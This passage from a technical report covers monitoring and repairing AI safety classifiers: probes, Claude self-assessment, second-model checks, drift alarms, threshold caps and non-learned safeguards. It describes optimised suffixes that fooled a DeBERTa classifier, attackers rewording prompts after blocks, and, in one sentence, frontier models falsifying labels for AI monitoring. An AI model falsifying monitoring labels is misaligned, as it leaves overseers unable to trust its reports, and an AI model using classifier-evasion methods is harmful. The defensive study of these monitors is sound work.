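Those probes are the core of Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification. It relies on the fact that a safety classifier built from a language model still represents many features of a text that its own verdict ignores. A probe can use those features to apply a different policy. The method works as follows:

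1. A judge labels examples as safe or unsafe under the operator's written policy. The researchers used the language model GPT-5 Nano for this.
2. For each new item, the classifier gives its verdict, and the monitor copies the activations behind it, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers.
3. If the classifier passed the item, one probe estimates the probability that this was a mistake. If it blocked the item, a different probe does so.
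4. If the estimated probability of a mistake is above one half, the system reverses the verdict.

Separate probes for passed and blocked items agreed with the policy more often than one shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

Across three classifiers and two datasets, the method caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed. The change in the share of harmless items blocked ranged from −5.3 to +7.0 percentage points. Agreement with the judge rose in all six combinations, but agreement with human labels rose in only four. For WildGuard on one dataset, agreement with human labels fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. The judge agreed with people on only 93% of that dataset, so the probes had learned some of its errors. A monitor can therefore share failures with the source of its labels as well as with the classifier.

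The same estimates can signal drift without new labels. If they are well calibrated on current traffic, their average over passed items equals the share of passed items that are harmful. On the test data, the estimates were off by a little over one percentage point on average. An error of that size would hide the missed cases in the worked example, where only 0.005% of passed conversations are harmful. Drift can also degrade the calibration that this check depends on.

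The drift alarm therefore uses counts instead of the average. For passed and blocked items separately, it counts how many verdicts have an estimated probability of being correct below 0.5 and how many below 0.95, and runs a test similar to CUSUM on each count. The separate counts indicate the direction of the drift. The first alarm always came from the passed items when the researchers added new categories of harm, and it came from the blocked items when they added harmless items that the classifier wrongly blocked.

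An alarm starts a repair loop. People or the judge label 300 recent items, and the system refits the probes while leaving the classifier unchanged. It then tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items. It accepts the probes if, compared with before the drift, the detection rate is no more than 5 percentage points lower and the false-positive rate is no more than 5 points higher. If the probes fail, the loop adds 300 more labels, up to 1,200, before it recommends retraining the classifier.

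In 100 simulated episodes of drift, the loop ended with an accepted repair in 79, using a median of 600 labels, including those for the test items. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, it did so in 87. These figures overstate how much the loop repaired, because the new probes had a higher detection rate than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 episodes. The rate was the same in 27 and lower in 8, and the median gain was 1.4 points. Many of the old probes were apparently still within the tolerance or close to it.

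The small test sets also made the verdicts unreliable. After the loop failed to repair one episode, the researchers retrained the classifier, which then met the standard with new probes. But on a larger test set, the original classifier with refitted probes also met the standard, so the retraining may have been unnecessary.

A probe on internal states cannot detect faults that occur before the classifier reads its input. If the software cuts a long prompt to its first 1,000 characters, neither the classifier nor the probe receives the rest. Updating the classifier can also break the probe, as Duan found, so the operator has to refit and retest the probe each time. The method needs access to the classifier's activations, which commercial moderation services generally do not provide.

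### A model that rates its own conversations

A chatbot can also rate the conversations it has just had. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction hidden from the user. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason.

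The model still has its calculations for the conversation in memory, so the rating needs only the instruction and a few more tokens. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the added computation is under 2%, while a separate safety model that rereads each conversation can take nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates measure agreement with another model, so they leave out any harm that the stronger classifier missed. According to 凤凰网, Claude Fable 5 learned to make these ratings from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the stronger classifier was similar to Mythos Preview, the 78% partly measures how well Fable 5 imitates the model that wrote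 its training examples.

There is better evidence that the ratings add something to Anthropic's other filters. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used them to find large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. According to 凤凰网, one customer of the developer interface accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The ratings also led Anthropic to a group that used Claude Code to automate romance scams. When Anthropic left cyberattacks or fraud out of the training examples, Claude still recognised most such cases, so the method can find kinds of misuse that nobody has built a filter for.

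The ratings apply to individual conversations, so they serve as a check on a classifier's health only when the operator compares them with the classifier's decisions and has people read the conversations on which the two disagree. In the worked example, suppose that self-assessment flags 1% of harmless conversations and 78% of harmful ones, independently of the classifier. Among the 990,047 conversations that the classifier passed, it would flag about 9,900 harmless ones and 37 of the 47 harmful ones.

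An audit of 3,000 of these conversations would find about 11 missed cases, compared with 0.14 in a random audit of the same size. If the classifier's detection rate fell to 75%, the audit would find about 58. The comparison would make the fall obvious with fewer labels than any of the audits described earlier. It would still miss harmful conversations that both passed, so the operator also needs some random audits.

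O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt that misled Claude during the conversation may also distort its self-assessment. A small moderation model understands less of the context, but the attacker's framing has not already led it to cooperate. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity when users try to bypass safeguards.

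One experiment partly supports the objection. According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block attacks in real time reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. The report attributes this limited effect to feedback, since attackers could see which message triggered a block and try another wording. The experiment does not show how many attacks would have misled the self-rating without that feedback. Anthropic keeps the ratings hidden, groups them by customer each night, and leaves real-time blocking to other safeguards.

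Self-assessment also changes with every new version of the chatbot. In a test of four models of different sizes, the detection rate at the same false-positive rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. A sudden rise in disagreements after an update could therefore mean that the filter got worse or the rating got better. To find out which, the operator can have the old and new models rate the same stored conversations.

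### A second model

D3M measures disagreement among variants of one model, but an operator can also compare the classifier with a model that someone else built. Leong tested this on 49 harmful prompts whose optimised suffixes had fooled the DeBERTa classifier. Llama Guard flagged 37 of them, Text-Moderation flagged 46, and GPT-4o mini, a general language model instructed to rate risk, flagged 41. GPT-4o mini also gave false alarms on 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

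The second models succeeded because the attack had targeted only DeBERTa. Leong then gave an attacker full access to two versions of a larger DeBERTa model and ran the algorithm against both. The attack ended with both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. The operator should therefore keep the second model's identity and scores secret, though an attacker may still use trial and error to find wordings that fool both models.

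A different design does not guarantee independence. In Leong's tests, another version of the same model caught attacks about as well as models with a different design, though four models are too few to rule out a difference. Two models' training data, and the inputs they handle poorly, may matter more than their architecture. Most of the general language models Leong tested gave a harmful prompt about the same score with or without the suffix, so the attack rarely worked on them. But they were weaker on non-English prompts, and any classifier with the same weakness would share those failures.

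Agreement between the models is also ambiguous. In another test, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 both gave harmful prompts high scores, averaging 0.81 and 0.78. Disagreement between them flagged only 1 of 50 prompts, but the first model's scores didn't need correcting. Two models that both scored these prompts at 0.05 would have agreed just as closely. Determining whether the models are both right or both wrong requires planted tests and human labels.

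### Separate data, code and staff

A second model still fails along with the first if both receive the same damaged input. If a software fault deleted the last user message from every conversation, both models would score the same incomplete text and agree. A separate monitor can detect the fault if it copies a sample of conversations as they enter the system and compares each copy with the text the classifier received.

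Separate code matters for similar reasons. If both models' replies went through the program that turned blanks into 1.0, both would seem to rate every prompt as dangerous. The reference sample also needs separate storage, because a job that overwrote it with recent scores would make drift look normal.

Staff outside the team that built a classifier can catch the team's mistakes in judgement. The team chose the classifier's threshold, its policy and the kinds of attack in its tests, and the same assumptions may shape any monitor the team builds. Separate staff can choose different tests, and they should be able to raise a health alarm without the team's permission. They also need access to raw inputs and labels, because a monitor that receives only the team's summary depends on the team's code and choices.

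A separate monitor costs more than a probe and has less information about the classifier. Sandoval and Topcu also trained a monitor that used only the words and word fragments in each conversation, not the classifier's internal states. It caught 7% to 56% of the missed harmful items, compared with 29% to 81% for the probes, and was worse in all six combinations. An operator with a limited budget may therefore do better using a probe for everyday monitoring and a separate monitor to check a small sample.

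### Common-cause failure

The value of a second monitor depends on how often it fails together with the first. Suppose two health monitors each miss 5% of the faults that a classifier develops. If their failures are independent, they both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of faults. But one event, such as a damaged reference sample, may disable both, which is called a common-cause failure.

Let p be each monitor's miss rate and β the share of its failures that come from such common causes. The probability that both miss a fault is then approximately

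βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers independent failures that coincide. If the monitors share a tenth of their failures, the result is 0.005 + 0.045² = 0.70%, nearly three times the figure for independent monitors.

| Share of failures in common | Two monitors that each miss 5% | Three monitors that each miss 5% | Two monitors that each miss 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
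| None | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% | 0.50% |

Under the table's assumption that a common cause disables every monitor at once, adding a third monitor with the same weakness reduces the joint miss rate only from 0.70% to 0.51%. Halving the shared failures of the first two, from 10% to 5%, would reduce it to 0.48%. Moving one monitor's data to separate storage may therefore help more than adding another monitor.

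Two monitors with no data, code or staff in common can still miss the same faults because some faults are hard for both to detect. Suppose a tenth of faults are subtle, and each monitor misses 41% of the subtle ones and 1% of the rest. Each then misses 5% of all faults. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 1.7% of all faults, almost seven times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent across all faults.

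Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar limit in machine vision. A backup camera helps when the first camera breaks, but it does not help a detector trained on pedestrians in summer clothes to recognise pedestrians in winter coats, because both cameras show the same unfamiliar coats.

An operator can estimate the overlap by testing the second monitor on faults that the first one missed. The second monitor would miss about 5% of these if the failures were independent, and 14% if the monitors shared a tenth of their failures. But collecting 100 misses from a monitor that misses 5% of faults takes about 2,000 simulated faults, and the operator would then have to distinguish about 5 joint misses from 14. A small test cannot establish independence, so the operator also has to list what the monitors share, including suppliers, base models, training data, label sources, storage and administrators.

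Shared failures can also make missed cases look rarer than they are. If two filters are independent, the operator can estimate the total number of harmful conversations as

(number the first caught × number the second caught) / number both caught.

In the worked example, the classifier catches 953 harmful conversations a day, self-assessment catches 780, and 743 are caught by both. The estimated total is 953 × 780 / 743 = 1,000, which is correct. If self-assessment still caught 780 but included only half of the 47 that the classifier misses, the overlap would rise to about 756 and the estimated total would fall to about 983. The operator would conclude that the classifier misses 30 harmful conversations a day when it actually misses 47.

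### Checks on the health monitor

A health monitor can also stop working without reporting an error. It might compare today's scores with yesterday's by mistake, or send its alarms to an address that nobody reads. The operator can check for such faults by running drills. One drill feeds the monitor stored scores with 0.5 added to each harmless score, which should raise an alarm, and another feeds it the unchanged scores, which should not. A third gives it planted-test results with a 25% miss rate. A drill meant to raise an alarm should end only when the person on duty confirms that the alarm arrived.

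The monitor should also send a report every day, even when nothing is wrong. A missing report counts as a fault, just as a missing score does.

Labels need their own check, especially if a language model supplies them. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers engaging in misconduct, including falsifying labels for AI monitoring. People should relabel a random sample of the items a model labeled, and the monitored models should not be able to change the labels or the reference sample.

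Anthropic used both a model and human readers to review the contractor chats. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 examined every message sent during the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the system. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

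Reading flagged transcripts could not show how much Sonnet 5 had missed. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone with harmful intent could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

The chain of checks has to end, and each check should be simpler than the one before it. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors because it makes them more reliable. A learned classifier may need a statistical health monitor, but a scheduled drill is enough to check that monitor, and a person who notices when a report fails to arrive is enough to check the drill.

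Adding another layer of checks can gain little. Suppose the health monitor breaks silently once every two years, and a weekly drill finds the problem after 3.5 days on average. The monitor is then out of action about 0.5% of the time, so a perfect check on the drill could reduce total misses by at most about half a percentage point. If the monitor also misses 5% of classifier faults while it is working, the operator would gain more from improving the monitor or reducing the failures it shares with the classifier.

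## Responding to a health alarm

A health alarm does not identify its cause. If the false-positive rate in the worked example doubles, the reason may be a software fault, a new group of users or a model update, and each needs a different repair. An operator who adjusts the threshold first may hide a fault that needed fixing. The work should therefore follow this order:

1. Confirm that the data pipeline works.
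2. Find out which inputs moved.
3. Measure the false-positive rate and the detection rate.
4. Switch to a safer mode if either rate has broken its limit.
5. Reset the threshold, retrain the classifier or replace it.

If a single missed case could be catastrophic, the safer mode should come first and the investigation afterwards.

### Finding the cause

The quickest test of the pipeline is to rerun stored inputs from the reference sample through the live system. An unchanged classifier gives the same input the same score, apart from rounding differences. If the scores differ by more than rounding, the fault lies in the software or the classifier's version, and the operator should restore the last version that worked. If they match, the traffic has probably changed. The stored inputs should include very long ones, because a fault in how the software truncates long inputs would affect only those.

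The next step is to compare groups of inputs, such as those from one product, in one language or of one length. Let w be a group's share of harmless traffic and r its false-positive rate, with a prime (′) for the values after the change. Then

change in the overall rate = Σ (w′ − w) r + Σ w′ (r′ − r).

The first sum is the effect of a new mix of groups, and the second is the effect of new error rates within them. In the earlier example, biology students grew from 5% to 15% of harmless traffic, and the first sum accounts for the whole rise in the overall rate from 1% to 2%. Raising the threshold for everyone would lower detection across all traffic and still leave the students with more false alarms than other users. Training the classifier on harmless biology questions would address the cause.

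The operator then needs fresh labels to measure both error rates. Even a small set of harmful tests is informative. The average score of 200 independent harmful conversations has a standard error of 1/√200 = 0.07, so the operator can easily tell whether harmful scores rose by 0.5 along with the harmless ones. If both error rates are within their limits, the alarm may reflect a wave of attacks that the classifier is catching, and the classifier needs no repair.

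### A safer mode

Investigation and retraining can take weeks, and a classifier that has exceeded its limits should not be the system's only safeguard in the meantime. Suppose the scores of harmful conversations fall by 1, and missed cases rise to 250 a day, above the operator's limit of 100. Lowering the threshold to 1.718 would cut missed cases to 100 a day, but it would also flag about 43,000 harmless conversations a day. No review team could read that many, and refusing them all would drive users away. Sending the flagged conversations to a less capable model, which could do little harm if misused, would inconvenience users much less than refusing them.

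A lower threshold helps only if the scores still carry information. If a fault gives every input the same default score, the operator has to send all affected traffic to the fallback or switch the feature off. If only long prompts cause trouble, the operator may just need to restore the old length limit.

The operator should decide in advance who can start the safer mode and what measured error rates are required to end it. Otherwise, the operator may end it in response to user complaints before the repair is ready.

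### The cost of resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold takes minutes and needs no training, but it can lower the detection rate. Suppose harmless scores have risen by 0.5 and harmful scores have not moved. Raising the threshold by 0.5 restores the original false-positive rate of 1%, but it also moves the threshold closer to the harmful scores, so the detection rate falls to Φ(4 − 2.826) = 88%.

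| Threshold | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Detection rate | Missed cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 (unchanged) | 3.4% | 33,900 | 95.3% | 47 |
| 2.6 | 1.8% | 17,900 | 91.9% | 81 |
| 2.826 (full reset) | 1.0% | 10,000 | 88.0% | 120 |

The full reset would make the alarm count look normal but raise missed cases from 47 to 120 a day. The operator's limits were 20,000 false alarms and 100 missed cases, so the full reset breaks the limit on missed cases, while a threshold of 2.6 meets both limits. A reset should therefore aim to meet the operator's limits rather than restore the original false-positive rate.

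Resetting the threshold cannot work if harmless scores have risen too far. If they have risen by δ, the threshold must be at least δ + 2.054 to keep the false-positive rate at or below 2%, and at most 2.718 to keep the detection rate at or above 90%. Once δ exceeds 0.66, no threshold satisfies both conditions, and the operator has to retrain or replace the classifier.

Resetting the threshold does not reduce detection if both curves have moved by the same amount. If harmful scores had also risen by 0.5, a threshold of 2.826 would restore the detection rate to 95.3%. A model update that rescales every score can have this effect. Medical risk models can drift in a similar way. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk at a hospital where 20% do, even if it still ranks patients correctly. Evidence of this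 kind of drift favours recalibrating the model over retraining it.

Before a reset goes live, the operator should measure both error rates at the new threshold, using data that was not used to choose it. The operator should report the detection rate separately for each attack family, because raising the threshold slightly can leave an entire family undetected if its scores lie in a narrow band.

### Drift compensation in smoke detectors

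A simple smoke detector sounds an alarm when its sensor signal reaches a fixed threshold. Dust in the sensing chamber slowly raises the signal in clean air, so the detector becomes more sensitive and eventually gives false alarms. Some detectors correct for this by raising their own thresholds, which is called drift compensation. QUNDIS's *What does dirt compensation or dirt forecasting mean?*, a smoke alarm maker's guide, describes keeping the distance between the threshold and the clean-air signal constant. For a classifier, that would mean keeping the headroom constant.

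Raising a smoke detector's alarm threshold can compensate for dust because smoke adds to whatever signal the dust produces. The signals with and without smoke rise together, so the higher threshold preserves the detector's response to smoke. The same adjustment can make a learned classifier miss harmful inputs, because its scores for harmless inputs can rise while its scores for harmful inputs stay the same.

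The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Fire Detection and Alarm Systems* (2024), which adopts the international standard ISO 7240-7 unchanged, acknowledges that any compensation for dust makes a smoke detector less sensitive to a real but gradual increase in smoke. It therefore limits total compensation to 0.6 times the initial threshold, so the threshold can rise to at most 1.6 times its original value. If a steadily growing fire would set off an uncompensated detector after 4 hours, a compensated one must respond within about 6.4 hours.

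The standard sets no response time for fires that grow more slowly than this, on the assumption that dangerous fires grow faster. Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda, engineers at the detector maker Xtralis, argue that a fire that takes five hours to develop could therefore go undetected indefinitely. They read the limit on total compensation as not applying to such slow changes. If it did apply, a fire that kept growing at that rate would set off the alarm within eight hours.

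The engineers also point out that the rules do not require a detector to reverse its compensation, so a day of smoke from a local forest fire could leave it insensitive after the air clears. Xtralis sells detectors that do not use drift compensation, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the gap is visible in the standard's text. The engineers built a test rig that holds smoke at a steady low level for hours, and they recommend testing whole detectors this way as well as analysing their software.

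When compensation nears or passes its limit, the detector needs cleaning, and the signal for this differs from a fire alarm. A Honeywell fire panel manual on ManualsOnline lists two such messages, DIRTY1 for dust close to the allowed limit and DIRTY2 for dust past it. Maretron's *Helpful information regarding Smoke/Heat Detector* describes a detector that signals trouble if it stays outside its approved sensitivity range for more than 24 hours.

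### A cap for a learned classifier

A program could adjust a classifier's threshold every week to hold the false-positive rate at 1%. If harmless scores rose by 0.02 a week, each adjustment would look trivial, but the threshold would reach 3.366 after a year. The classifier would then miss 263 harmful conversations a day instead of 47, while the daily alarm count would fall only from 10,953 to about 10,740.

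Suppose instead that the operator lets the program raise the threshold by at most 0.3 from its original value. The program reaches this cap after 15 weeks and triggers a health alarm. By then, missed cases have risen to 85 a day, which is still within the limit. If nobody responds, further drift produces false alarms, which reach about 56,000 a day by the end of the year. The cap limits the hidden damage from missed cases and makes further drift hard to ignore.

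The operator should measure the cap on upward adjustments from the original threshold, not from last week's, because many small increases could otherwise add up to any total. The program should also lower the threshold again when harmless scores fall. The cap offers no protection if harmful scores fall, so planted tests and audits have to continue.

An automatic adjustment can also hide a real attack. Suppose the program holds the total number of alarms at 10,953 a day instead of measuring the false-positive rate, and attacks grow slowly from 1,000 to 5,000 a day. The program would raise the threshold to about 2.50, so the number of alarms would not rise with the attacks. The classifier would miss about 330 harmful conversations a day, compared with 235 at the old threshold.

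A rise from 2.326 to 2.50 is well within the 0.3 cap, so the cap would not reveal this attack. The program should adjust the threshold using only inputs that reviewers have confirmed are harmless. The operator can test this safeguard by slowly adding harmful conversations to a copy of the traffic and checking whether the threshold moves, as Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda did with smoke.

### An automatic correction that failed silently

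More complex corrections can fail without moving the threshold much at all. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tested one on the same four classifiers as its drift monitor. The method, conformal prediction, uses labelled examples to decide when a classifier is certain enough to give a verdict:

1. For each of 300 labelled calibration inputs, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer.
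2. Find the cutoff that about 90% of these values do not exceed.
3. For a new input, calculate the same value for "harmful" and for "harmless", and keep each answer whose value is at or below the cutoff.
4. Give a verdict if exactly one answer remains. Otherwise abstain, for example by asking a person.

Coverage is the share of inputs whose correct answer is among those kept. It should be about 90%, but a shift in traffic can reduce it. After a health alarm, the system therefore gives each calibration input x a weight,

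w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is high for inputs that are more common in the new traffic than in the old. It then recalculates the cutoff with these weights. To estimate them, Leong trained a simple model, a logistic regression, to tell old inputs from new ones by their embeddings. The system kept every weight between 0.1 and 10.

The table shows coverage when the new inputs were paraphrased harmful prompts.

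| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting helped only DeBERTa. For the other three classifiers, the logistic regression separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so every calibration input looked completely unlike the new traffic and received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, reweighting had no effect. The same failure occurred with the two other shifts Leong tested, jailbreaks from public collections and prompts with optimised suffixes. DeBERTa gained only 2 points on the suffixes.

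The system reported no error, and a standard diagnostic, the effective sample size, could have misled an operator. It is calculated as (Σw)² / Σw² and estimates how many examples contribute to a weighted result. A low value usually signals a problem, but here the value was at its maximum of 300 because the weights were all equal.

Perfect separation was possible because each embedding contained 768 to 4,096 numbers and there were only a few hundred examples. With so many numbers, a model can separate almost any two small groups. Leong confirmed this for Text-Moderation by randomly splitting inputs from a single source into "old" and "new". The logistic regression labelled 94% of its training examples correctly, but on other examples its AUC was 0.53, about the same as guessing. DeBERTa's embeddings are the same size and did not collapse in this test, so size is not the only factor.

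Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to the 32 combinations of numbers that vary most. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The 69% appears to be ShieldGemma's coverage without reweighting. The earlier failed attempt, which didn't reduce the embeddings, had already raised ShieldGemma's coverage to about 76.5%, so the reduction added about 13 points. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, the weights collapsed for both classifiers.

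These gains are weak evidence that the repaired method would work in service. Leong measured them on only one of the three shifts and did not record how often the system abstained. When the system abstains by keeping both answers, the input counts as covered, so a system that always did this would have 100% coverage and decide nothing. Also, all the calibration inputs were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, which breaks the method's assumption that only the mix of inputs has changed.

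The failure is clearer, and an operator can check for it. The model that separates old inputs from new ones should work on examples outside its training data, and few weights should be at their limits. The corrected system also needs a test on labelled examples of the new traffic before anyone relies on it.

### Retraining or replacing the classifier

If no threshold meets both limits, the classifier itself has to change. The evidence from the first three steps usually points to one remedy.

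| Finding | Remedy | Test before the change goes live |
|---|---|---|
| Stored inputs get different scores | Repair the software or restore the old version | Stored inputs get their original scores again |
| Both curves moved together, or some threshold still meets both limits | Reset the threshold | Both error rates on separate data, by attack family |
| Certain inputs get wrong scores, and labelled examples of them are available | Retrain | Old and new tests, followed by a silent run on live traffic |
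| The classifier lacks the necessary information, or its design cannot use it | Replace | All of the above, including tests of the health monitor |

When the policy changes, the classifier usually has to be retrained too, after people have relabelled the examples. Replacing the classifier is better when more examples would not help. For example, a probe for Gemini that averaged its token scores missed nearly all long attacks, and combining the scores differently fixed most of this without training on long prompts.

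Retraining can introduce new errors. Guan and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new data loses some of what it had learned. For example, a medical model might stop recognising a rare condition. Mixing old examples into the new training data or leaving part of the model unchanged reduces the risk.

A total score can hide such a loss. Suppose an operator has 20 tests for each of ten attack families. After retraining, the classifier catches 19 attacks in a new family, up from 2, but only 8 in an old one, down from 20. The total rises by 5, even though the classifier now misses 12 of the 20 attacks in the old family. Each family therefore needs its own minimum detection rate, which the operator should set before seeing the results. Sandoval and Topcu's repair loop similarly accepted new probes only if their error rates stayed within a fixed tolerance.

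After these tests, the new classifier can score live traffic for several days while the old one still makes the decisions. Reviewers then read a sample of the conversations on which the two disagree. The new classifier should take over a small share of traffic first, with the old one kept available in case it needs to be restored. Switching classifiers also requires a new reference sample and a restart of the health monitor.

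### Anthropic's biology classifier

An update to the filters on Claude Fable 5 is an example of such a change. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. This is why the harmless question about protein tripped the filter. The system sent requests that the classifier flagged to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

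The company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company therefore added a safety margin, which also blocked requests that were very likely harmless. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while the classifier improved.

The update of 7 August 2026 had four main steps:

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates blocked from permitted content, and described harmless uses in detail.
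2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Staff created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
4. They checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research with possible harmful uses, while letting more harmless requests through.

In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The system still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. The false alarms that the update corrected came from a deliberate margin in the boundary the company chose at launch, not from drift.

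Anthropic published no missed-case rate from before or after the change, so readers cannot tell from the 85% drop in false alarms whether detection got better or worse. In the worked example, an operator could cut false alarms by 85%, from 10,000 a day to 1,500, by raising the threshold to 2.97, but missed cases would rise from 47 a day to 151. A retrained classifier that gave harmful conversations an average score of 4.64 could achieve the same cut without missing more cases. Anthropic states that its classifier got better at telling harmless requests from risky ones, which would favour retraining as the explanation. Measuring how much of the drop came from that improvement would require detection rates on the same harmful tests before and after the change.

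### Changes agreed in advance

An operator that writes its own acceptance tests can also relax them when a new version fails. US rules for medical devices limit this. A manufacturer normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each.

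The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives more detail on each part:

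- **The changes** should be few and specific, and each should have its own performance test.
- **The acceptance criteria** should be in the plan before the maker develops the change.
- **The test data** should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites.
- **Automatic updates** are possible, and the FDA suggests that makers set boundaries on their range, much like the cap on a smoke detector's compensation.

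The recommendations are not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a retrained model fails the plan's criteria, the maker has departed from the plan and will probably need a new application before releasing the model. Selling a device that departs from its plan can lead to seizure or a court order. Plans also limit flexibility, because they cover only the changes that the maker foresaw.

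*IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a September 2026 article from the insurer Medmarc, reports that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final for AI devices but still a draft for other devices. The IMDRF, an international forum of regulators, has also published guidance on such plans for all medical software. The forum assumes that a device keeps its original purpose through every planned change.

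A medical device that uses generative AI may depend on a general-purpose model that another company updates. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers whether device makers may need to monitor that underlying model as well as their own, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA is inviting comments on the paper, which sets no new requirements.

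## Whether learned classifiers need non-learned safeguards beside them

Even a well-monitored classifier can let harm through for days before anyone notices the problem and fixes it. A safeguard that doesn't depend on the classifier can limit the damage in the meantime. Many such safeguards are non-learned, meaning that people specified their behavior instead of fitting it to examples.

| Safeguard | Example | Typical weakness |
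|---|---|---|
| Cap | A bank stops any transfer above £500 | Many small transfers |
| Permission | An AI agent can read a database but not delete from it | Someone grants more access than the task needs |
| List of known items | A website compares uploads with known abuse images | New items |
| Physical interlock | A machine stops when someone opens its guard | A worn or bypassed switch |
| Simple verified controller | A recovery system pulls an aircraft out of a dive | Wrong assumptions about the aircraft |

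A list of known items detects harm, as a classifier does, and can likewise miss cases. The other four safeguards limit harm by restricting what can happen, whether or not anything has flagged an input as harmful.

A rule can be non-learned even if it uses a number that came from data. The bank may study years of fraud before it chooses £500, but anyone can read the rule and predict what it will do with a given transfer.

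### A cap on payments

Suppose a bank's fraud classifier has the error rates of the worked example, and fraudsters attempt 1,000 transfers a day. The bank also caps every transfer at £500.

| State of the classifier | Fraudulent transfers missed a day | Largest possible loss a day |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 47 | £23,500 |
| Harmful scores down 1 | 250 | £125,000 |
| Complete failure | 1,000 | £500,000 |

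Without the cap, these losses would have no fixed upper limit. A single missed transfer of £200,000 would cost more than a whole day of drift does with the cap. Detection is still needed alongside the cap, because the possible loss is 21 times as high with a failed classifier as with a healthy one.

The £500,000 bound also assumes that fraudsters make no more than 1,000 attempts, but the cap on each transfer does not limit the number of attempts. Someone who takes over an account holding £5,000 can empty it in ten transfers. The bank should therefore also cap the daily total for each account. It could also cap the daily total that all customers send to new payees, which would limit the day's loss however many attempts fraudsters made. But once fraud and ordinary payments together reached that total, honest customers could not pay anyone new until the next day.

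Caps also block legitimate payments. If 3% of a million honest transfers a day exceed £500, the cap stops 30,000 of them, three times as many as the classifier's false alarms. The bank will want to make exceptions, but if it lifted the cap whenever the classifier gave a transfer a low score, the cap would no longer stop fraud that the classifier misses. Phoning the customer to confirm the transfer would avoid this, because that check doesn't depend on the classifier's score.

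### What a fixed rule offers

An attacker cannot get a £501 transfer past the cap by rewording the attached message or translating it into another language. The cap also stays the same when engineers retrain the classifier or update the model underneath it.

A fixed rule is also easier to check. The operator needed about 50 to 200 planted tests to notice that the classifier's detection rate had fallen to 75%. One planted transfer of £501 shows whether the cap works on the route it takes, so the bank needs only a few tests for each route, such as the website, the phone app or scheduled payments. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) similarly argues that monitors for neural networks are generally easier to test than the networks themselves, because a monitor's task is better defined.

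The third advantage is that a cap and a classifier share fewer causes of failure than two classifiers do, and the earlier calculation for pairs of monitors showed how much shared causes matter. A cap and a classifier can still fail from the same cause. A software fault that recorded every amount as zero would disable the cap and mislead any classifier that uses the amount. The same administrator may also be able to switch off both.

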